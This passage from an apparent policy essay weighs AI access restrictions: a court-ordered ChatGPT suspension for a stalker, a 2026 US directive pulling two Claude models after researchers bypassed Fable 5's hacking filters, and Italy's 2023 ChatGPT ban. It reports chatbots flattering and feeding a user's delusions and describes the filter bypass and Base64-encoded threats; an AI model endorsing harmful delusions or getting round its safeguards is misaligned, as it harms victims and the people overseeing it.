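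The application also predicted that ChatGPT would feed his delusions again. This prediction was based on the behavior of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT in February, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. He had been in custody since January, and Doe's evidence concerned the old model, though newer ones might have treated him much the same way. Protective orders rarely have this problem because a person, such as Paul Dyer, is still the same person a month later.

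The order may still have been right, because the threats alone were alarming and OpenAI, which had the logs, could have corrected any mistake about them. But the legal test did not require Kahn to decide directly whether the man was dangerous. Doe's lawyers asked for an ordinary injunction, and California courts decide those by weighing the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Her lawsuit accused OpenAI of negligence, and Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) notes that it raised novel questions about AI liability. A judge applying this test could refuse to cut off a very dangerous user because the company had probably done nothing unlawful.

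### The man who was not in court

Doe's lawyers called their request an "ex parte application", but they notified OpenAI's lawyers by email on Thursday morning, and OpenAI's lawyers said they would appear. The user, who was not a party to the case, was absent on Monday.

Dyer also misses the first decision in his case, but he soon gets his own hearing. The suspension in Doe's case lasted 23 days, close to California's usual 21-day limit for a temporary protective order. However, the hearing at the end of it was between Doe and OpenAI. The man had no automatic right to speak there, so the short time limit protected him less than it would have protected Dyer.

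His absence also distorted the comparison of harms. Doe's lawyers wrote that the burden of complying with the order was "zero" because OpenAI suspends accounts routinely. That was nearly true for OpenAI, but if the judge counts only the company's loss, C is close to zero, and so is the threshold C/(C + H). Almost any suspicion would then justify cutting someone off. The user's loss belongs in C even though he is not a defendant. The lawyers also asked the judge to waive the injunction bond because OpenAI would lose no money, though a bond would have covered only OpenAI's losses.

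A provider has little reason to defend a user in this position. If it resists and the user hurts someone, it faces terrible publicity and perhaps a large damages award, whereas giving in loses it one subscription. Suppose Dyer asked a court to make OpenAI cut off Marsh and attached a few edited screenshots in which she seemed to be planning to attack him. OpenAI could check them against its logs, but it might find it cheaper to suspend her and say nothing. Courts would then grant such orders, including those sought by abusers, without anyone contesting them.

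The simplest remedy would be to make the user a respondent. A court could suspend his account first, then send him the papers and hold a hearing within days. The usual reason for secrecy would be weaker by then, since he would discover the suspension as soon as he tried to log in. Doe's former boyfriend would probably also have needed someone to act for him. A man found incompetent to stand trial can't properly understand the case against him or help with his defense, so he is poorly placed to protect his rights in a lawsuit between two other parties.

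Doe could also seek an ordinary protective order against him. She had already obtained an emergency one, and her lawyers said she wanted the logs partly to support a request for another. Such an order would cover voicemails and texts, which he could send without any AI, and he would have a chance to answer it. But it works mainly through the threat of arrest, which may not deter someone with severe delusions, while a block on his account does not depend on his cooperation.

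### The user's right to speak

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, written before the ruling, Volokh notes that Doe's lawyers had not discussed whether the order would interfere with the man's ability to create speech with ChatGPT. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech against the government, so OpenAI, as a private company, can close an account without violating it. But a court is part of the government, and Volokh argues that a judge who orders a company to close the account raises a First Amendment problem. He asks whether a court could also make Google cut someone off from Gmail because he had used it to commit crimes.

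Volokh's research assistant, who listened to the hearing, reported that OpenAI relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* to raise the user's rights. In that 2017 case, the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to children, even to read the news or look for a job. OpenAI argued that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would be similarly too broad, because it would also stop the user from looking up ordinary information. As Volokh understood it, the judge did not discuss how the order affected the man's speech rights.

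The order is easier to defend than the North Carolina law in *Packingham*, which applied to everyone on a register, whatever they had done online. Kahn's order applied to one man, whom Doe accused of using ChatGPT against her. It blocked him from one company's service for about three weeks and left him free to use the rest of the internet.

The order was broad in another way, though, since it covered everything he might want from ChatGPT. A narrower order could have told OpenAI to block any conversation that mentioned Doe. He might have evaded that filter by calling her something else, and the filter would have done nothing about his delusions. Whether a complete block was necessary depends on what the judge thought the danger was. A filter might have been enough to prevent further fake reports about Doe. Only a complete block would help if any long conversation could make the man more violent,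 but Doe would then need evidence that the chatbot was causing his violence and wasn't just a place where he talked about it.

Volokh accepts that the order might be justifiable. The state can restrict the speech of people it jails or commits to a hospital, and this man had been in jail and under a commitment order. Volokh thinks the case for an emergency order is strongest when a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell.

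Doe's case only partly meets that description. A court had found the man incompetent to stand trial, but no court had found that he committed a crime. According to Doe's application, the charges were dismissed when the court released him. A person can be unfit for trial without being dangerous. The arrest and the threats are still evidence, but they would have carried more weight if a judge had heard from him, or from someone speaking for him, before relying on them. The federal gun ban upheld in *Rahimi* applies only after the respondent has had an opportunity to be heard.

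The short time limit is probably the best argument for the order. Three weeks without ChatGPT is a mild burden for most people, and much milder than losing a home. Extending the block for a year without hearing from the man would be much harder to defend.

### Whether a block would stop him

Kahn's order bound only OpenAI. The man could try to open a new account under another email address, and OpenAI would have to recognize him to block him. According to Doe's application, the company had promised the Canadian government in February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, that it would "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards". That promise is not evidence of how often people got around a ban.

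He could also have used a competing chatbot without breaking any term of the order. How much this would have helped him depends on the task. According to the complaint, he used ChatGPT to put a death threat into Base64, a simple code that turns text into a string of letters and numbers. Any competing chatbot could do that, and so could many free websites. He told the recipients to paste the message into "any AI" to decode it.

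The user could have produced the fake reports nearly as easily with another major chatbot, since all of them can write quickly. Doe's lawyers argued that the volume of the reports made the harassment much worse, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the complaint on the "volume and speed" at which GPT-4o let him write them.

Encouragement may be harder to replace. The man wrote that ChatGPT had at first told him he was "metabolically broken", and that it accepted his findings only after thousands of hours of input. A new chatbot might also have been more skeptical at first, but he had saved large numbers of files that he could upload to it, and flattery is common among chatbots. The Decoder cites a study in *Science* which found that language models endorse users 49% more often on average than humans do, even when the users'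 actions are harmful or illegal.

Displacement could therefore have been high, but it weakens the case for blocking one user less than the case for withdrawing a system from everyone. Suppose that leaving this man online, if he was dangerous, would be 100 times as bad as wrongly suspending him. With no displacement, suspending him is justified if the probability that he is dangerous is above about 1%. If 90% of the danger would remain because he could use other chatbots, that threshold rises to about 9%, and a judge could reasonably have put the probability well above that. The same displacement ruled out withdrawing the invented chatbot from its 100 million users.

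A block can still cause harm if people rely on it too much. Doe might take fewer precautions because she believes the man has lost his access, while he is using a rival product that nobody is monitoring. A suspension also stops the provider from seeing his plans, so the police might lose a source of warning.

### What happens when the company decides

Providers ban users without court orders, and the emails in the complaint show how OpenAI did it in this case. The company told the man which category of rule he had broken but not which messages had broken it. It cut him off immediately and set no end date. He appealed without knowing exactly what he was accused of doing. OpenAI rejected the appeal, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no further requests. It reversed the decision a day later without giving him a reason.

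This was faster than any court but had the opposite gap, because the company heard from the user and did not know that Doe existed, or at least did not contact her. When she wrote to the company, it gave her no way to track her report or to appeal if it did nothing. OpenAI already had grounds to act, since its rules prohibited harassment and the profiling of individuals.

The user's later arrest does not quite prove that the first decision was right, though Doe's lawyers argue that it does and present the August reversal as an obvious mistake. The software had flagged him for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. An employee who read his conversations might have concluded, correctly, that he was writing about sleep apnea and not building a weapon, without ever asking whether he was a danger to a former girlfriend. The reversal could have been right about the weapons and still have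 left a dangerous stalker online. OpenAI has not published its reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

The permanent changes that Doe's lawsuit seeks include a rule that OpenAI may not disregard or reverse a safety flag without "documented review and justification". This would take little work, since an employee would only have to write down what the flag was for, what the conversations contained and whether they suggested any other danger. A judge could later read that note instead of guessing from the titles of conversations. The rule should also apply to bans, since a user who loses an account by mistake needs an explanation as much as a victim does.

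One case can't show how often providers ban harmless people or reinstate dangerous ones. A company's reversal rate would help only a little, for the same reason that withdrawn petitions don't measure false claims. Many wrongly banned users may open another account instead of appealing, and a reversal can be a mistake. If OpenAI included this man in its statistics, it would presumably count him as wrongly banned. As with petitions, a better measure would need an independent review of a random sample of flagged accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

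## The 2026 suspension of two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Unlike the order in *Doe v. OpenAI*, which cut off one man because of what he might do with a chatbot, the Commerce Department's order involved no judge and led to every user losing access because of what some of them might be able to do with the models.

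According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share one underlying system, which could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block help with hacking. The dispute began when someone got past those filters.

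### From launch to restoration

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people on the various sides. The table combines that account with Anthropic's and the one in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
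| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and demand that it take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 26 | Commerce allows a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 |
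| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of June 18 that the models were still unavailable, so some web pages are wrong to date the restoration to that day.

The partial approval of June 26 applied to Mythos 5, the more dangerous version. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which exempted the listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. This order makes sense if officials worried mainly about who had access, because they could approve Mythos 5's users by name but could not do that for the general public.

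### The 90 minutes

The 90-minute deadline came from the 1 p.m. phone call, although many accounts attach it to the written directive. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no details. That deadline passed with the models still running. The written directive came almost three hours later and took effect immediately.

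There is less evidence for the 90-minute figure than the number of articles repeating it suggests. An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic also gave the figure to Fortune (2026), but that source could be the same person who spoke to Axios.

Officials describe a longer conversation, and one told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be mostly true, because Anthropic seems to have left the model online while it argued that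 the bypass was minor, and officials seem to have taken the argument as a refusal.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had raised the possibility of export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign company's access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore knew that the government might use this power, but had only a few hours' warning before the government used it over Fable 5.

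### What Commerce put in writing

Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export, without first making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic instead covered every "foreign person" in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

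Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, allows Commerce to require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

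Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. In the letter, Lutnick named the two models, required a license "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. That night, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible bypass.

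The letter did not mention American users, but Lutnick evidently meant to cut them off too. When Amodei said on a call that evening that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

Lawyers disagreed about whether export law covers using Fable 5 over the internet, since users receive only its answers and the model stays on a server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible. Export rules cover "technology", which includes information needed to develop controlled items, and some of the model's answers could arguably be such information. But he thought a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

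Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself "release" it, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay responds that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules exclude that version from this kind of control.

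Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had published three opinions treating remote use of software as outside export law. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The regulation's test, "unacceptable risk", is even looser than the phrases in state protective order laws. A Massachusetts judge has to decide how likely abuse is, but the legislature has already decided that a "substantial likelihood" is enough. An official applying the regulation decides both how likely the danger is and how much danger is too much. The second judgment depends on how much harm the restriction would do, and Lutnick's letter contained no estimate of that either.

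### What the bypass showed

Amazon's researchers found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws when its filters should have stopped it. In one case the model also wrote code showing how a flaw could be exploited. This account comes from Anthropic, and nobody in the government has contradicted it.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's output into working test scripts then took several manual steps. In her view, the researchers had asked for the kind of defensive work a security team needs from AI every day. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for caution, but thezvi had found nobody who disputed her description.

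Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and many weaker ones could find the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In the one exploit demonstration, all eight other models it named could match Fable 5, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the clearest evidence of displacement in any AI restriction so far. Anyone who wanted help with these tasks on June 13 could have gotten it from a competitor, or from another Anthropic model that the directive didn't cover.

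Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the test is easy to repeat, and a rival or a government laboratory could have embarrassed the company by getting a different answer. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

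A larger problem is that Anthropic tested only the tasks in the report. Thezvi gives the best reply on the government's behalf before rejecting it. The reply is that if the same wording could unlock Mythos 5's full abilities, it would not matter that Amazon's researchers had used it for something easy.

Anthropic responded that its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It said this bypass let through only requests within that margin, and that nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic, researchers from Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

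Thezvi suggests an experiment that would settle whether the bypass unlocked the abilities that officials feared. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, they would try to exploit it with Fable 5 using the bypass and compare the results with those from the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the bypass had not unlocked those abilities. Neither side is known to have published such a test.

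### The government's reasons

Sacks gave the fullest public defense. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, that it could let someone operate a cyberweapon, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to address the problem. He also noted that Anthropic had warned how dangerous Mythos was. Because the company had said its product needs strong safeguards, it can't easily dismiss a report that someone has bypassed them.

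An administration official responded to the complaint that officials had singled out one company by telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. This distinction is reasonable only if the bypass exposed capabilities that GPT-5.5 did not have.

Security agencies were alarmed about Mythos before Amazon called. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency, reportedly told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorized test. TechSpot dates that briefing to June 11, the day before the directive. The account is secondhand, but if accurate, it is good evidence that an unrestricted Mythos would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It doesn't show whether Fable 5's filters blocked access to those abilities.

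The agencies also worried about whom Anthropic had given access to Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) reports that the administration considered export controls over early access by "China-linked entities". The company in question was a South Korean telecommunications firm, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off its access promptly when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release.

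In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Any assessment the center made of the danger before June 12 is not public, and the only view of the safeguards attributed to it is the favorable one Anthropic reported.

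Mayer Brown criticized the directive's scope but thought the public record gave a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk from foreign military intelligence services, given the models' reported capabilities. That risk supports some restriction on those services, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the models from users in Britain or Canada.

Another explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The two had been fighting since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier fight. Even if the motive was hostile, the danger could have been real, just as a husband with a tactical reason to seek a protective order may still be telling the truth. But a hostile motive would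 be a reason to want evidence from someone other than the officials who had it.

### Compared with an ex parte order

The directive resembles Helen Marsh's temporary order against Paul Dyer mainly in its speed.

| Feature | Marsh's temporary order | The June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the complaint | The person in danger | Amazon and at least five other companies |
| Sworn evidence | A signed account of what Dyer did | None known |
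| Decision-maker | A judge with no part in the dispute | The Commerce Secretary |
| Test | "Reasonable proof" of past abuse | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use |
| Warning | None | A phone call about four hours before the letter |
| Hearing | Within 21 days, or 25 for good cause | None required |
| Length | Until the hearing | "Until further notice", which turned out to be 18 days |
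| Ending | A judge dismisses the case or issues a longer order | The Secretary withdrew the controls and could reimpose them |

Unlike Dyer, Anthropic could argue its side before the order arrived. Its executives told officials that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. But those officials wanted the restriction, and no neutral party heard the argument. Kessler confirmed that Commerce had not submitted the decision to other departments for review.

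The lack of a written accusation may have mattered more than the lack of a judge. Dyer's papers state that he is accused of shoving Marsh against a car on a certain evening, so he can answer that charge. Anthropic had to infer the charge from phone calls and a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Officials could also shift their emphasis from the bypass to Mythos in general without admitting that the original reason had failed. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had required, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

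Dyer could also have found out beforehand what behavior would lead to an order. A basic requirement of the rule of law is that people can know the rules in time to follow them, and a Cato Institute essay argues that the directive failed it. Ten days before the directive, the president had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

*Blazel* describes emergencies in which government may act before holding a hearing, and the directive only partly fits them. A model that could help foreign spies break into computers would involve an important public interest, and perhaps a special need for speed. But the officials in those emergencies acted under narrow laws, while Lutnick used a regulation about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict people everywhere.

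The directive lasted less time than California allows for a temporary protective order. But Dyer has a hearing on a set date whether or not he reaches an agreement with Marsh, and Anthropic had no such date. It could apply for licenses, which was hardly practical for a product used by the general public, or negotiate, and it chose to negotiate. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's final letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocks more harmless requests too.

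A settlement like this produces no finding on whether the original order was justified. Anthropic had a strong reason to fix the bypass, dangerous or not, because it wanted its products back, so the repair is weak evidence that the order was justified. Lutnick's statement that appropriate safeguards were now in place is also weak evidence, because he would have needed some such reason to reverse himself even if the order had been unjustified.

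No court made a finding either. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented Legion. A short restriction can therefore end before a court reviews it, unless a hearing is automatic. The Pentagon's separate blacklisting of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk lasted long enough for a federal judge to strike it down in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

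### Was it a false positive?

Whether the directive was a false positive depends on which danger officials feared. Their statements support at least three possibilities.

| Feared danger | Share that other systems would leave in place | Judgment on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 helps the public find the kind of flaws in Amazon's report | Nearly all | The ability was real, but removing Fable 5 did almost nothing about it |
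| The bypass gives the public Mythos-level hacking ability | Little | Probably a false positive |
| A hostile state gets Mythos 5 through one of Anthropic's partners | Little | Unknown |

If officials feared that Fable 5 could help people find simple flaws, they were right. The directive was still a mistake, because the same help remained available elsewhere. This is an error of displacement, which counting only false positives would miss.

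If officials feared that the bypass unlocked Mythos-level abilities, displacement would have been low, since they and Anthropic agreed that no other model was as capable. But the public evidence suggests that the bypass probably didn't unlock those abilities. A firmer conclusion would require the experiment thezvi proposed, and the government may have classified evidence.

The fear that Mythos 5 could reach a hostile state is the hardest to assess. The dispute over the telecommunications firm gave it some basis, although that firm had already lost its access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the Fable bypass. Even if the danger was real, it could justify cutting off questionable partners, or all of Mythos 5's users abroad, without restricting Fable 5.

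Whether the withdrawal is justified depends heavily on which danger is considered, as these invented numbers show. Suppose that withdrawing the models for 18 days costs users $900 million, the figure used earlier for an imaginary chatbot. If the danger is help with simple flaws, with total harm of $5 billion and displacement of 99%, the withdrawal would avert only $50 million in harm and couldn't be justified even if the danger were certain. If the danger is Mythos-level hacking by the public, with total harm of $50 billion and displacement of 10%, the withdrawal would avert $45 billion and be justified if the probability of the danger were above 2%.

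An official who had just heard about the bypass, and about Mythos breaking into classified systems, could reasonably have put the chance of the larger danger above 2%. The directive could then have been sensible on Friday afternoon and still a false positive. Even thezvi, who thought the government's technical claims were nonsense, believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case.

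That reasoning supports a withdrawal only for as long as it takes to check whether the larger danger is real. Anthropic wrote on the night of June 12 that it had confirmed that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the level of ability shown in the report. Government testers could have repeated that comparison over the weekend and run the harder experiment soon afterwards. If both had come out in Anthropic's favor, the probability of the larger danger might have fallen below 2% within days, and Fable 5 could have gone back online. The directive did not require anyone to run those tests or to reconsider the restriction after seeing the results.

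## What users lose when access is cut or narrowed

The thresholds for withdrawing the hypothetical chatbot assume that each user loses an average of $0.50 per day. If the average loss were $1, the probability of danger needed to justify withdrawal would double from 18% to 36%. The best evidence on these losses comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was offline for four weeks in spring 2023 and economists could compare Italians with people in neighboring countries who still had it.

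### Italy's urgent order

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, signed an urgent order against OpenAI without waiting for the authority's full panel. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for collecting data to train its models, processed inaccurate information about people, and did not check that users were at least 13, the minimum age in its terms.

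Formally, the order only stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, but OpenAI complied by blocking all users there on March 31.

The review was quick. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), OpenAI met the panel by video on April 5, and the panel ratified the order on April 8 and listed nine measures on April 11. OpenAI had to carry out seven by April 30 to get the order suspended. These seven included a public notice explaining how it trained its models, online forms for objecting to the use of personal data or correcting errors, and a screen that asked users their age. The other two, a plan for stronger age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on April 28, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

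The Garante might have achieved much of this without cutting off users, by setting a deadline and threatening a fine. Blocking Italian users did nothing about personal data that OpenAI had already used in training. But the block kept children out while there was no age check, and losing all its users in Italy gave OpenAI a strong reason to act within weeks.

Italian users lost access for those four weeks over accusations by the Garante that no court has confirmed or rejected. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the fine in March 2026. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI had a recognized base in Ireland by the time of the fine. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026)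 notes that the judgment did not examine the alleged violations.

### Two studies of Italian programmers

Programmers leave a public record of their work on GitHub, where they store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used this record to follow more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. The researchers compared activity in the four working days before Italy's ban with activity in the first four after it, then subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

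They found no significant effect on total output, but Italians became less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or requested improvement). On an average day 1.4% of users closed one, and the ban cut that by about a third.

Less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognize, and cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect. The evidence for higher output is fairly weak, since only one of their three output measures is statistically significant at the 5% level. They also counted anyone who had opened an account since 2017 as less experienced, which would include experienced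 programmers who joined late.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The paper measured output by whether users published a finished version of a program, which only 2.4% did on a typical day. The drop appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organization, and their total activity did not measurably change. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper replaced this one and had a less dramatic result, so the 50% figure is a poor basis for estimating what users lose under a ban.

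Four days may be too short to see much of an effect. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban using four months of data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%. It also reduced the use of new programming languages, the study's measure of learning, by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

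Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners produced more without it. Both could be right, because a beginner might finish today's task faster without going back and forth with a chatbot, yet fall behind over a month without its explanations. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's shorter study, the benefit to beginners peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, which is consistent with this explanation. The results may also differ because the studies used different comparison countries and measures. Bonabi and colleagues' longer study is a better guide to a restriction that lasts for weeks.

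If a programmer's work is worth $300 a day, a 6.4% loss is about $19 a day, nearly 40 times the $0.50 assumed for the invented chatbot. If one user in 50 lost that much, the average loss across all users would rise by 38 cents. GitHub activity is only a rough measure of the value of someone's work, but by this calculation a small group of heavy users could account for most of C, the cost of a wrong restriction.

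### Workarounds

Italians could evade the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The ban did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

Because some users found workarounds, the studies probably underestimate how much users would have lost if access had been cut completely. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that workarounds were unlikely to have changed their results much. Many employers prohibit VPNs on company devices, so an office worker may have lost more than a freelancer at home or someone determined to misuse ChatGPT, who would not have been bound by such a rule.

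### What happened to share prices

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected stock prices by matching 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the European Union and Britain. Italian companies in the industries most exposed to ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, underperformed by about 9% while the ban lasted. Young and small companies also did about 7% worse than older and larger ones. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, perhaps because some established companies benefited when smaller rivals lost a cheap tool.

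A 9% fall is too large to be the value of one month's lost work. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI again, which would fit the finding that the exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Something else may also have hurt these companies then, although the researchers ran several checks for this. Either way, the 9% is not a good estimate of the cost of a four-week suspension.

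Their evidence on financial analysts is more direct because it compares analysts inside and outside Italy who covered the same company. During the ban, those in Italy became less likely than those abroad to issue a profit forecast. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper, adds that forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts who appeared, from their earlier reports, to have used AI, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

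### Why the same ban could cost more now

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, and most people used it by typing a question and reading the answer. Without it, they could go back to what they had done before it launched. A company that now uses AI agents to answer customers or test software may have no employee assigned to those jobs, so the work stops when the agents do. Connecting a different model also takes time, because someone has to check that it handles the same instructions safely.

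Users also have more good substitutes than in 2023, which tends to reduce their losses. Someone who used a chatbot for ordinary writing could switch in minutes. Losses have probably grown most for people who have built a process around one model.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, who gave up AI chatbots for four working days and kept diaries. They put off some tasks, abandoned others, and accepted lower standards in their writing. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". An English teacher took so much longer to prepare materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

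They also gained something. Several understood their work better when they had to reason it through themselves, and felt that the results were more their own. Some asked colleagues for help and found it more useful than a chatbot's. Benefits like these should count as a reduction in C, although people can get them at any time by choosing not to use AI.

The study probably understates how much users would lose under a sudden order, because its participants agreed to take part and knew when it would end. One said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week. The study also measured only practical dependence on AI, not emotional attachment. Someone attached to a companion chatbot may not accept a rival product as a substitute, so they could lose a lot even if all their work still gets done.

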